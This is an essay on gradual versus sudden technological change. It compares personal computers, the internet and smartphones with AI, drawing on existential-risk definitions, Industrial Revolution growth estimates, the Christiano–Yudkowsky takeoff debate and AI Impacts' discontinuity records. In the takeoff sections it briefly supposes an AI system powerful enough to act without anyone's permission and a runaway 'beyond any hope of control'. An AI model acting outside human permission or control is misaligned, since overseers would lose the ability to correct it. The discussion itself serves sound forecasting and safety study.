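# Gradual and Sudden Technological Change: Did Personal Computers, the Internet and Smartphones End a World, and Is AI Like Them?

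## The three technologies and two meanings of "the end of the world"

Personal computers, the internet and smartphones reached the public between the mid-1970s and the late 2000s, and they changed how people work, meet, shop and spend their free time. People who look back on those decades often say that a world ended. Other people, many of them philosophers and computer scientists, say that artificial intelligence could end the world, and some of them mean that nobody would survive. These claims are easy to confuse because they sound alike, but they differ in what people lose and whether anyone survives. We therefore can't conclude that humanity will come through AI because it came through the internet, or that AI must sweep away everything because the internet changed so much.

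Both claims appear in a New York Times column from April 2025. In *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive*, Ross Douthat wrote that great technological changes "swallow ways of life the new order renders obsolete", and he listed daily newspapers, Elks Lodges, shopping malls and the habit of dating among the things now at risk. Yet he expected nations, families, religions and great books to still exist in 2100, unless "the true A.I. doomsayers are correct". Apart from that exception, the losses he describes would leave survivors. He still calls them "extinction", and he does forecast shrinking populations as fewer people marry and have children, so a writer's choice of words doesn't reliably show which claim the writer is making.

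The critic Edward Mendelson wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2016 that human character changed "on or about December 2010", when everyone seemed to start carrying a smartphone. The phrase plays on a line of Virginia Woolf's. In his account, the change ended the part of an ordinary day when a person could count on solitude, with nobody watching or calling. Mendelson granted that such changes never line up exactly with changes in technology, and that much of digital life was taking shape before the personal computer. Still, his claim is about experience, and readers who remember 2005 can compare it with their own.

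The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) pointed out in *Existential Risks FAQ* that no existential catastrophe, a category that includes premature human extinction, has ever occurred. He also conceded that history is full of false predictions of doom. Those failures are a fair reason to distrust people who predict doom, but they are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because only a species that has survived so far can look back and count them.

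### From the Altair to the iPhone

In January 1975 the hobbyist magazine *Popular Electronics* ran a cover story on a computer kit, the Altair 8800. It cost $297, or $395 with a case, and came with 256 bytes of memory, according to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History*. That much memory holds about three lines of typing. Orders swamped the manufacturer within weeks, but most home computers remained kits for people with technical skills until 1977, when the Apple II, the TRS-80 and the Commodore PET came on sale. The Computer History Museum's *Computers for Everybody* describes these as products that required little expertise. The spreadsheet program VisiCalc followed for the Apple II in 1979. People could now calculate, keep records and write documents on their own machines, instead of needing access to one owned by a government or a corporation.

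When most users think of the internet, they usually have in mind the World Wide Web, a newer system of linked pages that runs on top of it. *A short history of the Web*, published by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, traces the web to a proposal that Tim Berners-Lee wrote there in March 1989. He had a server and a browser working by the end of 1990 and announced the software to the wider internet in August 1991. The web became more accessible in 1993, when the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser with windows and a mouse that soon ran on ordinary PCs and Macintoshes, and CERN made the web's source code royalty-free. Even then, the web carried only 1% of internet traffic, and the rest was e-mail, file transfer and remote access. The web let a person at a connected computer follow a link to a document on a machine in another country without knowing where the machine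 was or how to operate it.

On 9 January 2007, Apple announced the iPhone as a mobile phone, a music and video player and an internet device in one, priced at $499 or $599 depending on memory (Apple, 2007). Sales began in the United States on 29 June (Apple, 2007). Smartphones already existed, and in the January announcement Apple compared the iPhone's touch keyboard favourably with the small plastic keys "on many smartphones". But iPhone owners could read full web pages, fetch e-mail and look up maps almost anywhere, on the same device they used for calls.

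These dates are partly a matter of convention. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), the engineer Masoud Makrehchi places the start of the mobile and smartphone revolution in the late 1990s, whereas Mendelson's world ended in 2010. Both can be right, because a new technology arrives in stages. Economists distinguish three, which Paul Stoneman describes in *Defining innovation*. Invention is the generation of new ideas. Innovation, in the narrow sense, turns those ideas into products and ways of doing business, and diffusion is their spread among the people who might use them. The web's invention dates to a document from 1989, its innovation to 1990 and 1991, and its diffusion mostly to the years after 1993, which adoption statistics can trace. Someone who remembers the web arriving in 1998 is probably thinking of when it reached the family computer.

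Economists call a technology general-purpose if people use it across most of the economy and it prompts further inventions. Makrehchi gives steam engines, electricity and computing as examples, and treats personal computers, the internet and mobile phones as successive waves of computing, each built on the one before. On that reading, the three technologies are better understood as stages of one long change than as three separate shocks. A general-purpose technology doesn't necessarily spread quickly, and can take two generations to reach every workshop and office.

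### What "sudden" can mean

People call a technology sudden for at least three reasons: its performance may jump, its rate of improvement may rise and stay higher, or the public may adopt it quickly, regardless of how its performance changes. An example with invented numbers shows how one of these can happen without the others. Suppose engineers record the best performance of some machine every year, in arbitrary units, and a census records how many households own one.

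| Year | Best performance | Households that own one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 102 | 1% |
| 3 | 104 | 2% |
| 4 | 106 | 2% |
| 5 | 146 | 3% |
| 6 | 148 | 3% |
| 7 | 150 | 4% |

The jump in year 5 was plainly remarkable, and *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, offers a way to measure it. The survey defines a discontinuity as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation", and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. The machine gained 2 units a year before year 5 and 40 units in year 5. That is 20 years of progress at the old rate in one year, so the new machine appeared 19 years early. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

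In the other two senses, nothing sudden happened. After the jump, the machine went back to gaining 2 units a year, so its rate of progress was the same as before, and ownership rose by about half a percentage point a year throughout. Most households would not have noticed the jump, though someone who followed only the trade press would remember year 5 as a revolution.

Suppose instead that the jump never happened, but that from year 4 onward engineers improved the machine by 6 units a year instead of 2. Each of the first few readings (112, 118, 124) would look unremarkable. The first gain packs three years of old progress into one, which puts the machine two years ahead of schedule, well below the ten-year threshold. By year 14, however, performance reaches 166, compared with 164 in the history with the jump, and the gap keeps growing, even though no single year's gain stood out. Or suppose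 that performance still rises by only 2 units a year, but the manufacturer cuts the price by nine tenths, so that ownership goes from 2% to 40% in three years. Daily life would then change fast even though the machine had barely improved.

Real records show the same mixtures. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in land speed records when it treated the whole history as one straight-line trend, but the annual gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour soon after the first jet-propelled vehicle. Splitting the history into several shorter trends does produce jumps of 12 to 25 years, so the result depends partly on how the analyst models the past trend. Jumps and bends also occur together. Writing for AI Impacts about the Pyramid of Djoser, Katja Grace (2020) judged that the record-breaking monument was only the start of a period of faster building, and that a change in growth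 rate is commonly the more basic event behind a jump.

Gradual change can also accelerate so sharply that its difference from sudden change stops mattering to the people living through it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses the idea that AI systems might help improve AI systems, with each step making the next a little quicker. Strictly, this process would involve no discontinuity, but if the growth rate rose fast enough, outside observers would hardly be able to tell.

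The three consumer technologies look sudden or gradual depending on which of these senses one picks. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, called the iPhone "literally five years ahead of any other mobile phone". He had an interest in selling it, but even if he was right, five years is half of what AI Impacts would count as a moderate discontinuity. Mobile internet use did not take off at once either. Poynter (2015), a journalism institute, quotes a 2008 Pew report that called going online by phone "still a niche activity" in 2007. The Computer History Museum records that the TRS-80 sold 10,000 units in its first month, when its maker had projected 3,000 for the whole first year. The company had reason to be surprised, but 10,000 was a very small number in a country of more than 70 million households.

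The web's uptake comes closest to being sudden. By CERN's figures, the web grew from one server at the end of 1990 to 10,000 servers and 10 million users at the end of 1994. But CERN also describes its basic idea as a merger of computers, data networks and hypertext, all of which were already developing. The web could therefore spread quickly without a leap in any one of those technologies.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and the end of a world

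How much a change destroys is a separate question from how fast it comes. Extinction means that every human being dies. Existential catastrophe is broader. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the standard definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". The philosopher Toby Ord has a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity’s longterm potential", which Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, regards as essentially equivalent. Ord does not list extinction separately because extinction would itself destroy that potential.

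The broader term also covers futures in which people survive. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists a world without civilisation that can never rebuild it, and a world in which civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form. Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole planet. Such a takeover would qualify even if nobody died in it.

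*Homo sapiens* could also, in principle, disappear without an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. He uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its biology. He holds that if humans evolved into something else, or replaced themselves with intelligent machines, this would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Much would depend on what the successors' lives were like. That would not reassure most people who worry that AI will kill everyone, and it is a good reason to check whether a forecast concerns the death of all humans or existential catastrophe more broadly.

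Greaves prefers to think of humanity's "potential" as the expected value of its future, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability, rather than as the best future still possible. She imagines a world dictatorship that is almost certain to last for ever but has a 1% chance of falling. If potential means the best future still possible, the dictatorship has not reduced it, because a free future remains possible. That seems wrong. If a free future is worth 100 and permanent dictatorship 0, and freedom was certain before the takeover, the expected value falls from 100 to 1. The drawback of using expected value is that the definition of existential catastrophe then depends on value judgements, unlike a definition based on extinction. Two people can agree on every fact about a future society and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

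In everyday speech, "the end of the world" can also mean the collapse of civilisation. *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, counts such a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if it is global and irreversible. Bostrom applied the same test earlier in *Existential Risks*. He wrote that even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable for the species, because humanity could eventually recover.

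A world, by contrast, ends when people lose a way of life, with its activities, roles and standards, and go on living without it. Rivera García (2016), in *La historicidad radical del ser humano en Ernesto de Martino*, explains that the Italian anthropologist Ernesto de Martino drew a similar distinction between the end of "a" world and the end of "the" world. The loss of a way of life can be total and irreversible for those who suffer it, yet leave the prospects of the species much as they were.

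Bostrom grades risks by how many people and generations they affect, how badly, and how probable they are, but not by how fast they happen. One of his existential catastrophes is plateauing, in which progress levels off permanently, far below what civilisation could have achieved. That might take centuries and kill no one. Change can also be fast without ending a way of life. The land speed record, for example, rose about ninety times faster once cars had jet engines.

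## How historians and futurists tell gradual change from sudden change

Historians have developed several ways to decide whether a technological change was gradual or sudden. People who forecast the future of AI have developed others, and they often argue from the same past cases. A jump in the land speed record is easy to check, because each record has a speed and a date. The steam engine is harder to classify, because engineers took decades to make it work well, factory owners took longer to buy it, and economists still argue about when it began to matter.

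### Macroinventions and microinventions

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *Editor's Introduction*, a survey of research on the Industrial Revolution, sorts inventions by how far they depart from what came before. A microinvention is a small improvement to a known technique, often one that a worker or engineer discovers on the job. A macroinvention starts a new line of technology. Mokyr requires that its idea be new, that people be able to make it work with the skills and materials they have, and that it leave room for further improvement. He admits that no exact criterion separates the two kinds.

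Microinventions alone can add up to large improvements. Shipwrights made no radical change to planking or rigging between 1500 and 1800, yet the ships of 1800 were cheaper, more durable and more seaworthy than those of the fifteenth century. Mokyr thinks such improvements eventually run out unless a macroinvention opens a new field for them.

Mokyr's main example of a macroinvention is the steam engine. Before it, people got motion from muscles, wind and water, but gunpowder was their only way to turn heat into motion. Denis Papin built a prototype with a moving piston in 1690, and Thomas Newcomen built the first really successful engine in 1712. Newcomen's engine was large and noisy and used a lot of fuel, so its buyers were mostly mines, where coal was plentiful and flooding was a threat. The steam engine could transform the wider economy only after James Watt introduced a separate condenser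 in 1765, and Mokyr counts the condenser as a microinvention. Even this very radical invention therefore took several steps, and most of its importance depended on a later improvement.

An invention's importance can also differ greatly from its novelty. In 1783 people in France flew in a hot-air balloon. Mokyr ranks this among the most radical technological events of all time, although hot-air balloons never had much commercial use. A year later Henry Cort found an efficient way to turn pig iron, the crude product of blast furnaces, into the wrought iron that industry needed. His process used rollers, as ironworkers had for centuries, so the idea was not very new, but Mokyr calls it arguably the most indispensable invention of the era because iron had no substitute. The iPhone is more like Cort's process than the balloon. Apple built it largely from existing technologies, and it mattered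 because so many people came to use phones like it.

Mokyr defines the Industrial Revolution as "a clustering of macroinventions leading to an acceleration in microinventions". This definition combines a few sharp breaks in technique with a lasting change in the rate of improvement. It does not require a jump in national income, and on the best current evidence there was none.

### A revolution that barely shows in the growth figures

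Historians usually date the British Industrial Revolution to the years from 1760 to 1830. For about two decades the standard account of its growth came from the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who published their estimates in 1962. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated them and arrived at much slower growth. Mokyr sets several of these estimates side by side, in per cent a year:

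| Period | Income per person, Deane and Cole | Income per person, Crafts | Industrial output, Deane and Cole | Industrial output, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.9 | no estimate |

In the older estimates, the growth rate of British income per person tripled after 1800, which fit the popular idea of an economy "taking off". At that rate, the average Briton became about 61% richer between 1800 and 1830. Crafts's estimates put the gain at only 17%. He also estimates that income per person grew more slowly from 1760 to 1800 than in the sixty years before, even though those decades brought Watt's condenser and the first spinning machines.

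Much of the gap comes from the choice of price index. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, explains that Deane and Cole started from money incomes in a few benchmark years and adjusted them for inflation with an unsuitable index. More recently, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimated national output from the production side and found slightly slower growth in the first three decades of the nineteenth century than Crafts and Harley had.

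Mokyr uses a simple calculation to explain how dramatic inventions can coexist with such slow growth. An economy's growth rate is the average of its sectors' growth rates, each weighted by the sector's share of output. Suppose that a modern sector of cotton mills and ironworks grows by 4% a year and everything else by 1%. If the modern sector starts with a tenth of output, the whole economy grows by 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.3%. The modern sector's share then rises every year, and the economy's growth rate rises with it.

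| Years from the start | Modern sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 13% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 32% | 2.0% |
| 75 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 67% | 3.0% |

The economy's growth rate more than doubles in a century, but it never rises by more than about 0.02 of a percentage point in a single year. Nobody could detect so small a change in real statistics, especially the poor ones from the eighteenth century. The real sectors diverged in much the same way. Cotton output grew by 1.37% a year between 1700 and 1760 and by 7.57% a year over the next four decades, while growth in linen rose only from 1.25% to 1.44%. Mokyr (1997) writes in *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* that as late as 1830 one could travel through most of Britain without seeing a factory chimney.

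Some historians reject the lower estimates. Javier Cuenca argued that cotton prices fell faster than Crafts and Harley had assumed, so a given sum of money represented more cotton. His correction raises the growth of total output between 1760 and 1801 from 1% to about 1.4% a year. Over forty years, total output would then have risen by 75% instead of 49%. Since population grew by about 40%, income per person would have risen by roughly 25% rather than 6%. Crafts and Harley replied that Cuenca's prices imply a far larger cotton industry in 1770 than anyone had supposed. Peter Temin objected on different grounds: Britain kept exporting glass, buttons, candles and many other ordinary goods, which suggests that technical progress reached well beyond cotton and iron. Neither objection implies a sharp break in the growth of the whole economy.

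The size of the break also depends on the economic model. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, inferred English productivity from wages and population. Wages rose when plague killed many workers and fell when the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels. Later in the seventeenth century, wages began to exceed what the size of the population would predict, which is a sign of rising productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity began to rise in 1600, at about 2% a decade, and that growth sped up to 5% a decade after 1810. These estimates allow for the spread of steam power, which made land less important to production. Without that allowance, the same data give a much larger break in 1810.

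Crafts and Harley never denied that there had been an industrial revolution. Crafts also revised part of his own account in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, where he found that industrial workers' productivity grew faster than scholars believed in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. Mokyr justifies the word "revolution" by the permanence of the change as well as its speed. Periods of growth before 1750 had given way to stagnation, but the growth of the Industrial Revolution did not. By that standard, a change can take seventy years and still be revolutionary if society never returns to its old path.

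### Dating a technology by its use

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton objects that most histories of technology follow inventions. He thinks they should follow use, because most of the machines people live with are old. A list of inventions puts the age of steam in the eighteenth century, rather than the nineteenth, when most of the engines were working. Edgerton points out that steam was more important in 1900 than in 1800, both absolutely and relative to other sources of power. The German army of the Second World War, famous for its tanks and rockets, also depended on enormous numbers of horses.

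Edgerton adds that wide use doesn't prove importance. A technology matters to the extent that it does better than whatever people would otherwise have used. By this measure, steam mattered little before 1830, partly because, as Mokyr notes, good alternatives were available. Crafts cites his earlier estimate that steam added at most 0.014 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. Steam's largest effects came later, when it powered railways and ships and let manufacturers build factories in places without water power.

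Mokyr describes the same delay within an industry by comparing the best technique that any firm uses with the average technique across all firms. An invention raises the best technique at once, but the average rises only as other firms adopt it, and it can keep rising for decades after the best has stopped improving. People who study inventors will therefore tend to see sudden change where those who study ordinary workshops tend to see gradual change, even when both describe the same industry accurately.

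Dating technological change by when people use a technology works well for cloth and telephones but less well for weapons. No country has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, yet governments have planned around such weapons ever since. Historians could count deterrence as a use, because governments build bombs in order to threaten. That would not help with a technology whose first serious accident might leave no chance to recover, because a history based on use would show nothing alarming before the accident.

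### Change as a process and change as an event

Mokyr and Edgerton study inventions that people can trace step by step to earlier ones. Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history, thinks that Western societies increasingly imagine futures that can't be connected to the past in this way. *The Transformation of Historical Time* (Simon 2019) contrasts "processual" and "evental" change. In processual change, something keeps its identity as it passes through stages. The spread of education and the campaign for women's suffrage are examples, since each can be told as a story of people gradually gaining what they had lacked. In evental change, something new arrives in a single disruptive event and doesn't develop out of what existed before.

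Simon (2018), in *History Begins in the Future*, calls the second kind unprecedented change and defines it as the arrival of a subject "that has no origin and no past condition from which it could unfold". His favourite example is a machine more intelligent than any human. Unlike humans who are better educated because their schools improved, such a machine would not be a further stage of humanity. He puts nuclear war and runaway climate change in the same category, because people imagine each of them as a point after which humans no longer control their own condition. Decades of research may lead up to the event, but people expect the decisive transformation to come with the event itself.

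One objection is that events look disconnected from the past only to those living through them. Later historians nearly always find antecedents, such as the older work on hypertext and computer networks that preceded the web. Simon partly agrees. He says that "unprecedented" describes how people perceive a change rather than the change itself, and that his argument does not depend on whether any of these futures comes true. But he also thinks that searching for antecedents makes new things look familiar almost automatically. His example is the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which humans reshape the planet. Historians have traced it to the steam engine 250 years ago, to agriculture five to eight thousand years ago and to hunters eleven thousand years ago. If historians can find antecedents for anything, finding them in a particular case is poor evidence that nothing new has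 happened.

That is a fair answer, but if the contrast between gradual and sudden change is only about people's expectations, it can't help anyone predict whether AI will break with the past.

The Industrial Revolution is also a problem for the objection, because it shows that hindsight can make a change look more abrupt as well as less. If living through events made them look more abrupt, people at the time should have exaggerated what was happening. Some were amazed, such as the merchant Patrick Colquhoun, who wrote in 1814 that the rapid progress of manufactures "exceeds all credibility". But such references are relatively rare, and some political economists expected the progress to be temporary. Mokyr concludes that the Industrial Revolution seems bigger to us than it did to people then, because we know what followed.

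### From the singularity to growth modes

The idea that machines could produce such an event is older than the personal computer. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "technological singularity" in 1993 and put more weight than Good on unpredictability. He wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" (quoted in Simon, 2019, *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*).

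Good's argument gives a reason to expect each improvement to help produce the next, but it doesn't determine how fast this happens. The speed depends on whether machines get better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of machine ability takes two years. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the times are 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never exceeds four years. If each doubling instead takes twice as long as the last, the first five take 62 years. Neither case contains a jump, even though in the first, ability would pass every finite level within four years by a regular process. A real machine would reach physical limits before then.

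The economist Robin Hanson looked for large accelerations in the past by fitting curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he found that three modes of steady exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry, describe the estimates well. In his fit, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times faster than the mode before. The fitted curve is still approaching the 6.3-year doubling time, and world output has never kept up that rate for long.

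Hanson also estimated how easily each mode could replace the one before. Farming mostly substituted for hunting, while industry complemented farming, because factory workers needed food and farmers bought factory goods. This made the transition to industry smoother, even though the industrial economy grew much faster.

If a fourth mode brought an acceleration as large as either of the last two, world output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson says that the pattern only "weakly suggests" something of this kind within a century. His caution is justified, because two transitions are very few to generalise from and nobody measured world output in the Stone Age. His forecast has also varied widely. Two years earlier, in a short post titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) gave the world economy's current doubling time as 15 years and put the next mode's at between one month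 and four years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should extend the very long acceleration or the stagnation of recent decades, which would produce very different forecasts for the century.

Mokyr infers from his calculation that an abrupt change in a whole economy is mathematically impossible. This holds when the new sector grows a few percentage points faster than the old one, but not with Hanson's numbers. If the new sector again started with a tenth of output but doubled every two weeks, it would equal the rest of the economy in about six weeks instead of 75 years, provided it needed nothing scarce from the old economy, such as ore, electricity or official permission. Any such needs would slow it down, as the complementary relation between farming and industry suggests.

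### Slow and fast takeoff

People who work on AI use "takeoff" for the transition from AI systems of roughly human ability to systems that transform the world. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for whether takeoff is slow. As AI Impacts quotes it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Four years was also the upper end of Hanson's range in 1998. Christiano expects the same order at lower speeds, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

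"Slow" is a misleading word for Christiano's slow takeoff, in which world output would grow about six times as fast as it does today, and then much faster. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of 18.9%, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. A small country that has just found oil may grow by 19% for a while, but the world as a whole has never come near that rate.

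Two invented examples show how the test separates slow takeoffs from fast ones. Suppose world output grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in four successive years, and some time later doubles within a single year. This takeoff is slow because output had already doubled over the first four years. Now suppose output grows by 3%, 3%, 10% and 40%, then doubles in the fifth year. Everyone would have noticed the growth in the third and fourth years, but output rose by only 63% over the first four, so this takeoff counts as fast.

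Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely because, before anyone builds an AI system that can double the economy in a year, someone will probably have built one that is slightly worse. That system would already be enormously valuable, so people would use it. This argument depends little on the exact threshold. A slow takeoff therefore brings large changes earlier than a fast one, because weaker systems transform the economy before the strongest arrive.

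Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed this in written dialogues with Christiano that the institute published in 2021. His favourite precedent is human evolution, in which a fairly modest change in the brain produced an enormous change in ability. Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of chimpanzees and have a broadly similar layout, and the two lineages separated only several million years ago. Yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees have made no progress towards spaceflight.

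Yudkowsky has also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which shows how a gradual change can have a sudden effect when it crosses a threshold. If each neutron in a pile of uranium produces an average of 0.99 neutrons in the next generation, a starting stock of 1,000 neutrons practically vanishes after a thousand generations. If the average is 1.01, only 2% higher, the same stock grows to about 21 million.

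He also argues that analysts can usually find a smooth trend after the event because they can choose what to plot. A language model's average error in predicting the next word falls steadily as developers train larger models, but nobody could predict from that curve which new abilities would appear at which level of error. World output may be an especially poor guide. Regulation and slow adoption could keep early AI systems out of housing, medicine and much else. If total output therefore hardly grows before a system arrives that is powerful enough to act without anyone's permission, the four-year doubling will never happen.

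In response to the evolutionary argument, Christiano argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, whether or not they were good engineers, so large gains in the ability to build things or pass on knowledge could remain unexploited for millions of years. Progress was rapid once those abilities began to help them survive and reproduce. AI companies, by contrast, deliberately search for useful abilities and spend heavily on the search, which leaves fewer easy gains to be made in a single breakthrough. On this view, jumps are most likely where few people are trying or little is at stake. The first aeroplanes are an example, since they were a sudden advance in what humans could do but had little practical value for some years.

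Nuclear weapons fit Christiano's argument less well. The Manhattan Project had enormous resources, yet the bomb was still far more powerful than any earlier explosive. Heavy investment can therefore make a jump less likely without ruling one out. Christiano's side can answer that the bomb exploited a newly discovered physical process, and that physicists had seen the possibility years ahead. Much then depends on whether general intelligence is like nuclear fission, a distinct mechanism that a system either has or lacks, or is a large collection of skills that developers can improve one at a time. The histories of chimpanzees and aeroplanes cannot settle that question. Christiano's argument becomes stronger as more people and money enter the field. Yudkowsky's point about world output holds even if abilities improve smoothly, because it concerns how slowly the economy responds to them.

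### One event under several tests

These writers agree that steady causes can have abrupt effects, and that whether a change looks gradual or sudden depends on what one measures. AI Impacts likewise found that jumps in its speed records appeared or vanished depending on the choice of trend. The writers agree on little beyond that, as their approaches to personal computers, the internet and smartphones show. Hanson's series gives these technologies no separate mode, because it counts everything since the cotton mill as industry. Edgerton's method would date them by when most people came to rely on them. Mokyr was willing in 1997 to compare his own age with the Industrial Revolution, but only because antibiotics, advanced plastics and many other advances had accompanied microprocessors and the communications that go with them.

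An imagined case shows more clearly how the frameworks differ. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that designs a better successor within a month, and governments then keep all such machines out of hospitals, banks and building sites for ten years. The machine would immediately meet Mokyr's three conditions for a macroinvention, and by Good's reasoning an explosion may have begun. Edgerton would wait until the machines entered ordinary work. Christiano's test could not be applied until world output had doubled, and the takeoff might eventually count as slow. Yudkowsky would not take the ten quiet years as evidence of safety. For Simon, it would matter whether people regarded the machine as a better computer or as something other than the computer's next stage.

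None of these tests measures harm. The imagined machine might improve very quickly and never hurt anyone. Spinning machines barely changed British income per person before 1800, but by Mokyr's account they led to the destruction of India's cotton-spinning industry, and the demand for raw cotton helped slavery survive in the United States.

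## Records of technical performance over centuries

Christiano and Yudkowsky each argued from a few favourite precedents, such as chimpanzees, aeroplanes and the atomic bomb. A larger sample makes it harder to pick only the cases that suit an argument. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts collected records for 38 measures of technical performance, some going back thousands of years, to find out how often progress had jumped.

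### Turning a record into years of progress

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, many from people who answered questions online or hoped to win a bounty. For each technology they pursued, they chose something to measure, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and looked up the best recorded figure for each date. They then judged whether progress so far looked linear, gaining the same number of units every year, or exponential, growing by the same percentage every year (AI Impacts, 2019). They took the average gain between the first and last points of the trend as the normal rate of progress.

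They used that rate to calculate how many years early each new record came, such as the 19 years for the machine described earlier. They subtracted the years since the last record, so a technology that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once shows no discontinuity. Finally, a researcher judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. AI Impacts calls a jump robust if it passes this check.

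Nuclear explosives show how much the answer depends on the assumed trend. The usual measure of an explosive is the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of its weight. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945.

If explosives improved exponentially, the rise from 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years was two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes log₂(4,500 ÷ 2), or about 11.1 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years. If they improved linearly, they gained 1.5 units in a thousand years, or 0.0015 a year, and the remaining 4,498 units would have taken about three million years.

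AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the discontinuity at about 7,000 years on an exponential trend. Some of the difference from 5,600 comes from rounding the period covered to 1,000 years. The researchers' data seem to run from around the year 800 to 1942, and using 1,142 years raises the answer to about 6,400. They say only that a linear trend, or an exponential one that leaves out gunpowder, gives more than 3,000 years. None of these figures should be taken literally, but all are so far above a century that the bomb counts as a large discontinuity on any of them.

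Progress also stayed fast after the jump. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best explosive of 1960 at 5 million times the power of TNT. Explosive power had therefore doubled about ten more times in fifteen years, or once every eighteen months.

AI Impacts attributes the size of this jump to the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and that in atomic nuclei. The chain reaction, which Yudkowsky used as an analogy for self-improving AI, doesn't explain it. Grace warns that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons easily confuse a pile of uranium suddenly becoming reactive with a weapon suddenly outclassing its predecessors.

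The bomb is also a weaker counterexample to Christiano's argument about heavy investment than it first appears. Most physicists didn't believe that nuclear weapons were feasible until around 1939, and AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the American government may have spent so much on the Manhattan Project because a huge jump already looked possible. If so, researchers didn't have decades of heavy investment in which to find smaller improvements first.

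Atomic bombs may not have brought a sudden jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 in 2014 dollars for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Still, it fits an idea in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for every small improvement. But generals cared about more than cost per ton, and a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

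### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once and passed the robustness check. It estimates their sizes as follows.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
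| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
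| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one jump of this kind. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, or 38% in the twelve trends that had one. Most progress therefore came in smaller steps, but a forecaster who ruled out large jumps would have been wrong about those twelve trends.

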